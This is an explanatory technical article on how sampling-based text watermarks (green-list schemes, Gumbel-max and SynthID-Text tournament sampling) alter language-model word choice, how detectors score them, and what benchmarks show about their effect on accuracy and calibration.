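# How Sampling-Based Text Watermarks Affect Reasoning, Accuracy and Calibration in Language Models

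## How a text watermark changes the choice of the next word

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's output that lets the holder of a secret key estimate whether the model produced a given passage. The kind that large providers now use is applied as software picks each next word, so engineers call it a sampling-based watermark. It adds no hidden characters or extra words. Google has run one in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic announced one for its Claude models in August 2026. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark the content their systems generate in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026 (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026).

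Many users objected to the Claude announcement. Their most prominent complaint was that interfering with word choice must make the output worse, especially in program code. The worry seems reasonable, since a different word can be a wrong digit or a false date. Whether the harm occurs depends on exactly what the watermark changes about how the model picks words.

### From scores to a word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every entry. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Software draws one token at random in proportion to them, appends it to the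 text, and runs the model again.

The draw needs a random number. One simple way is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generate a random number between 0 and 1, and choose the token whose stretch contains that number. A token with a probability of 30% occupies 30% of the line, so it is chosen 30% of the time.

The random number matters much more at some steps than at others. Raschka's lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* contrasts a sentence about the weather, which could continue in several ways, with one about the capital of Germany, which could continue in only one. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, in bits. It is the sum of each token's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. It is zero when one token is certain and two when four tokens are equally likely.

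| Text so far | Next-token distribution | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "The weather today is cold and", temperature 1 | grey 50%, overcast 30%, gloomy 15%, cloudy 5% | 1.65 bits |
| The same, temperature 0.5 | grey 68%, overcast 25%, gloomy 6%, cloudy 1% | 1.17 bits |
| "The capital of Germany is", temperature 1 | Berlin 99.9%, a wrong token 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax step. A value below 1 widens the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the most likely tokens; a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time. Providers often also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the hundred most probable. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text in *Scalable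 watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. They apply the watermark after all such adjustments, so their claim to preserve the model's distribution refers to the adjusted distribution.

Entropy also depends on the model. Larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. A watermark therefore has less room to influence the next token in a strong, heavily trained chatbot than in the small base models used in much of the early research.

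### Changing the probabilities, or only the dice

Every scheme discussed here uses a secret number called the watermark key. At each step, the software typically combines the key with the last few tokens (four, in the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues) and scrambles them into a seed. The seed looks random, but anyone with the key and the text can compute it again. The two types of watermark differ in how they use the seed.

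A distortionary watermark changes the probabilities of the next token, even when averaged over all keys. The best-known example is the green-list watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which uses the seed to select part of the vocabulary and raises the scores of the tokens in it. Suppose that token A has a probability of 90% and token B 10%, and that the key doubles the weight of one of them before rescaling. If the key favours A, the probability of A rises to 94.7%. If it favours B, the probability of A falls to 81.8%. Both kinds of key are equally common, so the average probability of A is 88.3%. This is below the original 90% because the boost helps a rare token more than a common one.

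A distribution-preserving watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random number used to choose the next word with one supplied by a key. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two tokens, in which A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1. The key supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the software outputs A if the number is at most 0.9 and B otherwise. Over all keys, A appears exactly 90% of the time. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi could recognise the source of the moves. The Gumbel-max watermark, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, works on this principle, as does SynthID-Text's tournament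 sampling in its standard configuration.

Researchers also call distribution-preserving watermarks "unbiased", "distortion-free" or "non-distortionary", but they have not always meant the same thing. In the weakest sense, which Dathathri and colleagues distinguish from stronger ones, each token has its original distribution when averaged over seeds. Stronger senses extend this guarantee to a whole answer, then to several answers together. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) sets a cryptographic standard, under which only a person with the key can notice the watermark. The term "distortion-free" may refer to any of these guarantees.

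### How the detector adds up evidence

A detector with the key recomputes the seed at every position in a passage and checks how well the token there matches it. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. With a green-list watermark the check is a count. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a writer without the key will land on green about half the time, so T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For a passage with G green tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compute

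z = 2(G − T/2) / √T,

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

Suppose a watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%. A 25-token passage would then have 15 green tokens and a z-score of 1, which unmarked text exceeds about one time in six. A 400-token passage would have 240 green tokens and a z-score of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. Distribution-preserving schemes use other scores, but they also add up small pieces of evidence, so they fail on short passages too.

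A token contributes more to detection when the model's next-token distribution has higher entropy. "Berlin" follows "The capital of Germany is" whatever the seed, so its presence provides no evidence of the key. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that a distribution-preserving watermark cannot be detected at all if the model is deterministic. In their experiments, detection was also harder when entropy was merely lower. On two models without instruction training, 35 tokens sufficed for reliable detection even after random edits had corrupted 40–50% of the text. On Alpaca-7B, an instruction-trained model whose responses had lower entropy, only about a quarter of the responses were detectable, at a median length of around 100 tokens. Low entropy also makes distortionary watermarks harder to detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the passages their detector missed were typically ones in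 which the model was reciting memorised text.

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance by its detection rate. They score a set of unmarked texts, set the threshold so that 1% of them would trigger a false alarm, and report the share of watermarked texts that score above it. Nemecek and colleagues measured SynthID-Text this way on prose from two open models with eight and nine billion parameters. The detector detected 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400.

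Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, report a 97.3% detection rate for the same method. Their texts were about 500 tokens long, their three models were smaller, and they derived the threshold from theory instead of from a sample of unmarked text. Text length alone can hardly explain so wide a gap. A detection rate depends on the model, prompts, settings and detector, so it is risky to apply the figure to another experiment. Likewise, a claim that one watermark harms accuracy less than another means little unless the researchers first tuned both to the same detection rate, a condition known as matched detectability.

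### Why a single answer should score the same

For a watermark that preserves the distribution of whole answers, a short calculation settles what happens to average performance. Take one prompt. Let P(y) be the probability that the unmarked model gives the complete answer y, and let Pₖ(y) be the probability of that answer under key k. Suppose that for every possible answer, the average of Pₖ(y) over all keys equals P(y). Now let f(y) be any score for an answer, say 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if it is not. The expected score under the watermark is

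averageₖ [ Σ Pₖ(y) f(y) ] = Σ f(y) averageₖ [ Pₖ(y) ] = Σ P(y) f(y),

where each sum runs over all answers. The right-hand side is the expected score without a watermark. The only operation is a swap in the order of averaging and adding, and it works whatever f measures: a proof's validity, a date's accuracy, a reader's rating of the style.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, call this property downstream invariance. They argue that if the watermark lowered quality on average, someone without the key could use the drop to tell marked answers from unmarked ones, which is impossible when both have the same distribution. Their proof requires the seeds at different steps to behave as independent random numbers, because preserving each token's distribution separately is not enough to guarantee downstream invariance.

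The result also applies to one form of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model writes "I am 80% sure" in its answer, the squared difference between that figure and the outcome is a score on a single answer, so the watermark does not change its expected value.

The watermarked and unwatermarked answers to a particular question may still differ. The watermarked run may miss a problem that the ordinary run solved, and the reverse will happen just as often, as with any two runs of the same model.

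Wu and colleagues checked the prediction on 1,000 prompts with one answer each. For translation between Romanian and English, they used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The unmarked model scored 20.2 and tournament sampling 20.4, while a strong green-list setting scored 17.9. Contrary to the prediction, ITS-Edit, a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that preserves the distribution in theory, scored only 18.0. It reads its random numbers from one fixed list, so the 1,000 prompts did not each get a fresh key, which may explain the drop. But a related scheme with the same kind of list scored 20.5, so this is at best a partial explanation.

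### Four things the averaging argument does not cover

The calculation averages over all keys, but a provider uses the one key it has chosen. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a service that returns a random 0 or 1. The watermarked version returns the key itself, which is also 0 or 1. To someone who makes a single request without knowing the key, both values are equally likely, but the watermarked service returns the same value every time.

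The effect of using a single key mostly averages out in language models because the seed depends on the preceding tokens as well as on the key. Varied text produces many different seeds, so a test with a thousand different questions comes close to averaging over a thousand keys. Repeated wording, however, produces repeated seeds. With a four-token window, the seed after "the final answer is" is the same in every answer that contains the phrase, and if several continuations are plausible there, the watermark favors the same one each time. A score measured under a single key can therefore partly reflect the choice of key, which researchers can check by repeating the test with other keys.

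Wu and colleagues proved that no detectable watermark can preserve a model's output distribution when a user repeatedly sends the same prompt under one key. If every key reproduced the original distribution exactly, a detector could do no better than chance, so a detectable watermark must shift the distribution under some keys. Any fixed shift becomes measurable with enough answers. When they drew 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, the average translation score per prompt under tournament sampling differed from the unmarked model's by 2.5 BLEU points, compared with 0.12 between two sets of unmarked answers. These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the translations got better or worse.

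The shift matters to anyone who samples repeatedly, for example to take a majority vote or to treat agreement among answers as a sign of confidence. To reduce it, Christ and colleagues lengthen the stretch of text used to compute each seed until it contains enough entropy to make a repeated seed very unlikely. This makes the watermark fragile, since changing any token in that stretch breaks the mark in the next stretch. Dathathri and colleagues can extend their guarantee to several answers by keeping a record of past contexts, but this makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect and requires some extra computation.

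If the same few tokens occur twice in one answer, the seed repeats and the random numbers are no longer independent. Hu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every seed is identical and a series of coin flips comes out as all zeros or all ones. Real text shows milder versions, such as passages stuck in a loop. Kuditipudi and colleagues saw clear bias from earlier schemes in answers to the prompt "Give me a list of 20 movies." The standard fix is to draw the token without the watermark whenever the current context has already served as a seed. Without this fix, a scheme is not guaranteed to preserve the distribution of whole answers, even if it preserves the distribution of each token.

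Tournament sampling preserves the distribution when two candidate tokens compete in each match. With more than two, the watermark is easier to detect but distorts the distribution. Whether the averaging argument applies therefore depends on how a watermarking scheme is configured, not just on which scheme is used.

### Where a cost could enter, and what would show it

A distortionary watermark can reduce accuracy at a single step. In the example above, token A lost 1.7 percentage points of probability on average. If A is the correct digit in a sum, the chance of an error at that step rises from 10% to 11.7%, and a long calculation has many steps where this can happen. A good test of the effect compares scores on the same questions with and without the watermark, at several strengths, and reports the detection rate at each strength.

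A distribution-preserving watermark should cause no loss on single answers, so a measured loss would point to a violated condition or a faulty implementation. Noise makes such a loss hard to establish. Some of the most open choices in a solution are also among the most important. For example, whether the model starts with algebra or with trial and error may determine whether its answer is right. Keyed randomness will change how some solutions proceed, and so will any new random seed. A fair experiment therefore includes a seed control, which is a second unmarked run that shows how much two ordinary runs differ. It also needs many questions. If a model gets 60% right, a three-point drop equals two standard errors only with about 2,100 independent questions in each group, and many benchmarks are smaller.

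Testing how a watermark affects confidence requires a different experiment. When users judge a model's certainty by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, the result depends on how the answers vary together, which the averaging argument doesn't cover. A test would have to draw repeated answers under one key, do the same under several other keys, and compare the agreement with how often the answers are right. Collecting only one answer per question can't show how the answers vary together, however many questions the test includes.

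## Green-list watermarks on standard language tasks

Most of the evidence that watermarks make language models worse comes from the green-list scheme and its close relatives. These schemes change the model's probabilities, so theory predicts a loss of accuracy. The measured loss ranges from a few per cent of a test score to nearly all of it. Much of that variation comes from how strong the researchers made the watermark.

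### The algorithm

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the scheme to run on top of any model that samples its words, without retraining. At each step the software does four things:

1. It hashes the last token of the text so far, which means scrambling it into a seed. In the private version the hash also takes in the watermark key, and it can cover several preceding tokens.
2. It uses that seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
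3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax to the altered logits and draws a token as usual.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ before rescaling. The doubling in the earlier example corresponds to a δ of about 0.7. The standard setting in the literature, δ = 2, multiplies the weight by about 7.4. The version with a finite δ is called the soft watermark to distinguish it from an earlier "hard" version, which banned red tokens altogether and could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

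For a green share of γ, the detector's z-score for G green tokens out of T is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which reduces to the earlier formula when γ is one half. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 continuations of news text, each about 200 tokens long, with a small model called OPT-1.3B. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the average text had 159.5 green tokens where chance would give 100, a z-score of 8.4. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts at a threshold of z = 4. At δ = 1 it caught only 76.7%, so a provider who wants less distortion pays for it in detection.

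### How a small shift becomes a wrong answer

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at one generation step, a right one and a wrong one. Half the vocabulary is green, the two tokens' colours are independent, and δ = 2. The table gives the probability of drawing the wrong token when the unmarked model would have drawn it 10% or 1% of the time.

| Colours | How often | Wrong token, 10% unmarked | Wrong token, 1% unmarked |
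|---|---|---|---|
| Both green or both red | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Only the right token green | 25% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Only the wrong token green | 25% | 45% | 6.9% |
| Average | | 17% | 2.3% |

As in the earlier example, the good and bad colourings don't cancel out, because a good one can remove at most the original 10 points of error, while a bad one adds 35.

The small increase in errors in the 1% column compounds when an answer takes many steps. If an answer needs 20 such steps and any error makes it wrong, the unmarked model succeeds 0.99²⁰ of the time, or 82%. With the watermark, the average step succeeds 97.7% of the time and the full chain succeeds 63% of the time.

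This calculation assumes that the colours at different steps are independent and that the model never recovers from a mistake. A model that checks its work would lose less accuracy. The result also depends heavily on how sure the model is. At a step where the right token has a probability of 99.99%, the error rises only from 0.01% to 0.024%, and 20 such steps all succeed 99.5% of the time. The loss comes from steps where the model is fairly sure but not certain. How the remaining probability is divided has little effect. If the wrong 1% is spread thinly over many tokens, the average error is still 2.3%.

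Tests at the same δ can give very different losses depending on whether the software samples tokens or always picks the one with the highest score. Many tests use the second method, greedy decoding. A green token then beats a red favourite only if the favourite was originally less than 7.4 times as likely. The 90% token in the table was nine times as likely as its rival, so greedy decoding would always choose it, whichever tokens were green.

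### The original test on factual questions

In an appendix, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested two models, Google's FLAN-UL2 and BigScience's BLOOMZ, on 50,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The models saw no worked examples and answered by greedy decoding. The watermark used δ = 2 and a green list containing half the vocabulary. FLAN-UL2 matched an accepted answer exactly on 37.4% of the questions without the watermark and on 33.6% with it. BLOOMZ's score fell from 29.6% to 25.9%.

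The watermark reduced FLAN-UL2's correct answers by about a tenth and BLOOMZ's by about an eighth. With 50,000 questions, these losses are more than ten times the standard error. The researchers fairly described them as a drop of less than four points and as close to a worst case. The watermark also gave almost no evidence of the answers' origin. The answers were only five to ten tokens long, and their average z-scores were 0.4 and 0.26.

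The table shows that the watermark can lower factual accuracy when the model is unsure but its top choice is correct. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had argued that accuracy should hardly change, because the watermark cannot alter a confident choice and, when the model is unsure, is as likely to favour a true continuation as a false one. But when the top choice is correct, the watermark cannot improve on it under greedy decoding, where it can only keep that choice or replace it.

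### Nine tasks at equal detection rates

Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) ran a broader test in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, using three models with about seven billion parameters each. They compared the original green-list scheme with two variants, EWD and SIR. EWD generates text in the same way but gives more weight to high-entropy tokens during detection. SIR chooses the green list based on the meaning of the preceding text, so that paraphrasing erases less of the watermark.

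For every model and scheme, the researchers searched for settings that gave a detection rate of 75% ("moderate") or 95% ("heavy") on 50-token texts. Among the settings that reached the target, they kept the one that least harmed perplexity, a standard measure of fluency. For the green-list scheme at the moderate level, this gave δ between 1.2 and 2.1, close to the usual value.

They reported normalised scores, where 1 is the unmarked model's performance and 0 is random guessing. If a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, a normalised score of 0.9 means 77%. The results for the green-list scheme at the moderate level were:

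| Task | Test set | LLaMA 7B | OPT 6.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | BoolQ | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment of a review | SST-2 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Entailment (does one text imply another?) | CB | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Common-sense reasoning, multiple choice | HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Physical reasoning, multiple choice | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Questions about a passage | SQuAD v2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
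| Questions needing arithmetic on a passage | DROP | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| English to French | WMT14 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| English to German | WMT20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Mistral's 1.29 would mean that the watermark made it much better at arithmetic based on a passage, which is hard to believe. Single cells are evidently noisy, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Still, most cells are below 1, and the losses generally grow with watermark strength. At the heavy level, LLaMA's translation scores fell to 0.83 and 0.76.

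The translations also contained factual errors. LLaMA had to translate a headline about a member of parliament asking a minister to resign. In the watermarked version, the minister asked to be relieved of her duties. In another translation, a watermarked OPT model described a man facing murder charges as a convicted murderer.

The classification losses occur because every prompt in these tests ends the same way, for example with "Answer:", so the hash is always the same. Under a given key, each label therefore keeps the same colour throughout the test. If "yes" is green and "no" is red, the watermark pushes every answer towards "yes". The scores in the table are averages over keys, but a provider has one key. Ajith and colleagues found that a moderate watermark reduced OPT's accuracy on yes/no questions to chance for about 19% of keys. That is the probability that one particular label is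 green and the other red when a quarter of the vocabulary is green (0.25 × 0.75). On the entailment test, a key that boosted the correct label for only 6% of examples pushed accuracy far below guessing.

Multiple-choice scores barely moved, partly because of how researchers run such tests. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each option and picks the highest, so the model generates no text. HellaSwag options average 34 words, which is long enough that the share of green tokens in each is close to γ. Every option therefore gets about the same boost, and the ranking does not change. This does not protect accuracy when a chatbot reasons about the same question in its own words.

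The researchers tuned SIR to the same detection rate as the other two green-list schemes, but it still did worse than them almost everywhere. At the heavy level, it cut LLaMA's score by at least half on every task.

Ajith and colleagues also found some evidence that watermarking hurts better models less. The average normalised score was 0.92 for LLaMA 7B, 0.94 for LLaMA 13B and 0.93 for LLaMA 2 7B. That would fit the arithmetic above, since a better model is more often nearly certain of the next token. But the differences are small, and on DROP LLaMA 7B had the highest score, at 0.86, compared with 0.81 for LLaMA 13B and 0.79 for LLaMA 2 7B.

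### WaterBench and the price of marking short answers

The most alarming numbers come from a benchmark by Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *WaterBench*. They tested two chat models with seven billion parameters on nine tasks, using four watermarks from the green-list family. They too matched detectability before comparing quality, once at an average detection rate of 95% and once at 70%. The results for the soft green-list watermark on Llama 2 7B were:

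| Task group | Unmarked | 70% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 17.8 | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| Long answers to questions | 21.3 | 19.4 | 9.9 |
| Questions over several documents, and code completion | 37.5 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Summarisation | 23.3 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Following instructions | 54.7 | 19.0 | 0.6 |

The first four rows measure overlap with a reference answer. The last row gives the percentage of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the tested model's response to that of an older OpenAI model. Tu and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against those of three people, who each read 100 responses from each of five models. The people preferred the unwatermarked model 50.3% of the time, close to GPT-4's 54.7%, and agreed substantially with GPT-4 overall. The choice of judge is therefore unlikely to explain the large drop in instruction following.

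This result, however, comes from extreme settings. To reach 95% detection, Tu and colleagues made only a tenth of the vocabulary green and used δ = 10, which multiplies a green token's weight by about 22,000. If the right token has a probability of 99% but is red, and a wrong one with 1% is green, the model writes the wrong one 99.6% of the time. Because 90% of the vocabulary is red at every step, these settings come close to the hard ban on red tokens that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had abandoned.

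The watermark had to be this strong because the benchmark includes very short answers. With half the vocabulary green, a text needs at least 16 tokens, all green, to reach z = 4. The reference answers average three tokens in one factual task and fewer than two in the other. With a tenth of the vocabulary green, two green tokens are enough. For the 70% target, the researchers made three quarters of the vocabulary green and set δ = 15. A text then needs at least 48 tokens to reach z = 4, and the detector caught none of the short factual answers. The score on those answers still fell from 17.8 to 13.8.

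Tu and colleagues also noticed that some watermarked answers repeated a phrase until they hit the length limit. They offer the plausible explanation that a repeated phrase produces the same hashes, and therefore the same green lists, so tokens that were green the first time are green again and the watermark keeps favoring them. Lowering the score of the end-of-text token could have the same effect.

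Ajith and colleagues rightly criticised WaterBench for choosing settings arbitrarily among those that reached the target detection rate. Some of the losses it reports come from watermarking answers of one or two words, which a provider could leave unmarked. These losses are weak evidence about the effect of a δ of 2 on long text, for which Ajith and colleagues' results are a better guide.

### Why perplexity missed the losses

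Before these benchmarks, researchers mostly judged the quality of watermarked text by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A scoring model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(token) ),

where the sum runs over the T tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues scored text from OPT-1.3B with the larger OPT-2.7B and concluded that the watermark had a negligible effect on quality. As Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *WaterSearch*, put it, early tests of this sort suggested little loss of fluency, and tests on actual tasks then revealed a noticeable one.

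One reason is dilution. Suppose the same chain of 20 steps sits in a 200-token answer, and the watermark leaves the other 180 tokens alone. If the scoring model agrees with the unmarked model's probabilities, the average surprise at each of the 20 steps rises from 0.056 to 0.114. Averaged over 200 tokens, that raises perplexity by only 0.6%, such as from 4.00 to 4.02, while the share of correct answers falls from 82% to 63%. Perplexity gives a wrong digit in a sum no more weight than an unusual adjective, and a text has many more places for unusual adjectives.

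Perplexity can even improve as the text gets worse. *SimpleMark* (2026), which describes a newer watermark, notes that the logarithm of perplexity is the entropy of the watermarked text plus its divergence from the model's own distribution. A watermark that makes the text more monotonous lowers the entropy while raising the divergence. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the watermarked model continues a text about a ski resort by repeating a single sentence. That continuation has a perplexity of 1.18, against 4.58 for the sensible unmarked version. Unmarked models also fall into loops, which lower perplexity too.

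*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) contains a more extreme case from a different technique, which alters a model's internal signals while it writes. One setting produced little more than the words "singular" and "singularly", alternating over and over. The perplexity of that text was only 1.15 times that of normal text, far below the tenfold limit the researchers used to discard ruined output.

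Lower perplexity does not mean that the facts are right. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, measured how often models misstate facts from a supplied text. A green-list watermark with a 90% detection rate raised perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98 and cut accuracy by 12.9 percentage points. They then tried two remedies, and the one that lowered perplexity more recovered less accuracy. DoLa, a general method for reducing false statements, brought perplexity down to 2.84 but left an accuracy loss of 9.6 points. Shielding factual tokens from the watermark left perplexity at 6.20 but reduced the loss to 2.4 points.

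Papers still report perplexity out of habit. *Look It Up* (2026), which presents a scheme for hiding a longer message in the text, includes it only because it is customary, and warns that it is unreliable for short texts. Its watermark raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58 on 200-token texts. This shows that the watermark pushed the model towards less likely words, but not whether those words were worse.

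### Later work, and a common misreading

The green-list scheme has become the standard baseline for new watermarks, and much later work tries to reduce its computing time or its effect on text quality. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) speeds up the colouring step. In its basic version, the text has almost the same perplexity as that of the original implementation, and the quality loss still grows with a larger δ or a smaller green list. To reduce this loss, Lin and colleagues' method generates several versions of each stretch of text, one unmarked and the others under different seeds, and keeps the one that best combines similarity to the unmarked version with a high share of green tokens. On an extended WaterBench with Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, this raised the average score of the soft watermark from 17.6 to 21.5 at a detection rate of about 95%. Other researchers have found that green-list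 watermarks also reduce the quality of program code and medical answers.

Green-list watermarks scored lower than a distribution-preserving scheme on summarisation and translation in *BiMark* (2025). The paper tests summaries of news articles with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. The green-list watermark scored 37.5 at δ = 1.5 and 37.0 at δ = 2, against 38.3 for the paper's own distribution-preserving scheme. In translation, the green-list watermark's BLEU scores were 20.7 at δ = 1.5 and 19.6 at δ = 2, against 22.2 for the paper's scheme. The gaps are modest but grow with δ. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) tests another such scheme, DiPmark, on summarisation. ROUGE-1 was 38.55 without a watermark and between 38.52 and 38.62 at four watermark strengths, with all differences within the margin of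 error.

Readers still often take the green-list results as findings about watermarks in general, and the names encourage this. The WaterBench paper describes a benchmark for language model watermarks, but all four schemes in its main experiments favour a green list. Ajith and colleagues say that schemes like Aaronson's are outside the scope of their study, but readers can easily miss this when someone quotes only the size of a drop. Lin and colleagues list the unbiased watermark of Hu and colleagues among methods that still alter the next-token distribution and may therefore depart from the model's original behaviour. That is true under any single key, but by the averaging argument, expected accuracy over random keys does not change. In the 20-step chain, a watermark that preserves the distribution of whole answers would leave the success rate at 82%.

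In an appendix, Tu and colleagues tested the distribution-preserving scheme of Hu and colleagues. Its quality scores stayed high, but its detection rate was unsatisfactory, which they interpreted as the usual trade-off between strength and quality. A provider can make a green-list watermark easier to detect by raising δ and accepting more errors, but a distribution-preserving scheme has no such parameter.

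## Tournament sampling and the live test on Gemini users

SynthID-Text picks each word through a knockout tournament. Unlike most distribution-preserving schemes, it has two settings that make its watermark easier to detect. Adding layers to the tournament leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged, but using more than two candidates per match distorts them. Google runs Gemini with two candidates per match, which preserves the distribution, and compared this version with unwatermarked output on nearly 20 million live responses.

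### One match between two tokens

The software uses the keyed seed to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, which in the usual setting is 0 or 1 with equal chances. Dathathri and colleagues call these scores g-values. A match then has three steps:

1. The software draws two candidate tokens from the next-token distribution. The same token may come up twice.
2. It keeps the candidate with the higher score.
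3. If the scores are equal, it tosses a fair coin.

A tournament with m layers starts from 2^m candidate tokens. The software pairs them off, keeps the winners, and repeats this with new scores in each layer until one token remains. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "My favorite tropical fruit is", which a model continues with mango (50%), lychee (30%), papaya (15%) or durian (5%). Suppose a two-layer tournament draws mango, lychee, mango and durian. If mango and durian score 1 in the first layer and lychee scores 0, mango beats lychee, and a coin toss decides between mango and durian. If durian wins the toss, then scores 1 in the second layer while mango scores 0, the model writes "durian". A different key would give different scores and often a different fruit.

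### The rule for one layer

To derive how one layer changes the probabilities, let p(x) be the probability of a token x, g(x) its score, and G the total probability of all tokens that score 1.

Suppose first that x scores 1. Both candidates are x with probability p(x)². With probability 2p(x)(G − p(x)), one candidate is x and the other is a different token that also scores 1, and x wins half of these matches. With probability 2p(x)(1 − G), the other candidate scores 0 and x always wins. The total is

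p(x)² + p(x)(G − p(x)) + 2p(x)(1 − G) = p(x)(2 − G).

If x scores 0, it can survive only against itself or against another token that scores 0. That gives p(x)² + p(x)(1 − G − p(x)) = p(x)(1 − G). One formula covers both cases:

new p(x) = p(x)(1 + g(x) − G).

Over random keys, g(x) averages one half. G is the sum of p(y)g(y) over all tokens y, so it also averages one half. The bracket averages 1 + ½ − ½ = 1, so the average new probability is p(x).

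The table works this out for three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The eight possible sets of scores are equally likely.

| Tokens that score 1 | G | New p(A) | New p(B) | New p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
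| B and C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| All | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Most keys change the probabilities substantially. For example, when only A scores 1, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. One layer can at most double a token's probability, and the gains and losses cancel exactly across the eight rows.

The green-list watermark lacks this balance. When the right token has a probability of 99% and a wrong one 1%, a tournament layer raises the wrong token to 1.99% if only that token scores 1, and lowers it to 0.01% if only the right token does. The shift is 0.99 points either way. With δ = 2, the green-list watermark raises the wrong token by 5.9 points or lowers it by less than one.

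Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* by finding the rule that gives the highest expected score while limiting how much each token's probability can change under any one key. If they measure that change by its square, relative to the original probability, the rule is one tournament layer.

### Thirty layers

Researchers usually run SynthID-Text with 30 layers. Actually drawing the candidates would require about a billion for each word, so the software applies the formula to the list of probabilities 30 times, with each layer starting from the previous layer's output.

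Each layer's output probabilities equal its input probabilities on average, so the output of the whole chain equals the model's original probabilities on average. The proof requires the scores in different layers to be independent. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026), which builds on the same tournament, meets this condition by deriving each round's scores from a separate key and round number.

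Under a single key, repeated layers can push token probabilities toward 0 or 1. According to *TextSeal* (2026), tokens that score well in layer after layer gain probability exponentially. For example, a token with a probability of 1% rises to 72% if it is the only one to score 1 in seven consecutive layers. With only two tokens to choose from, this happens under about one key in 16,000. Far more often, the other token alone scores 1 in an early layer, and the rare token's probability falls to almost zero.

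With enough layers, nearly all the probability lands on one token. Averaged over keys, each token's probability stays the same, so that token must be x for a share p(x) of keys. A long tournament therefore amounts to an ordinary draw in which the key supplies the randomness, even though each layer on its own looks like a bias. Software engineer Sean Goedecke makes this point in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, responding to critics of the Claude watermark, which is a version of the same method. In Goedecke's example, a model that prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20% writes "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark.

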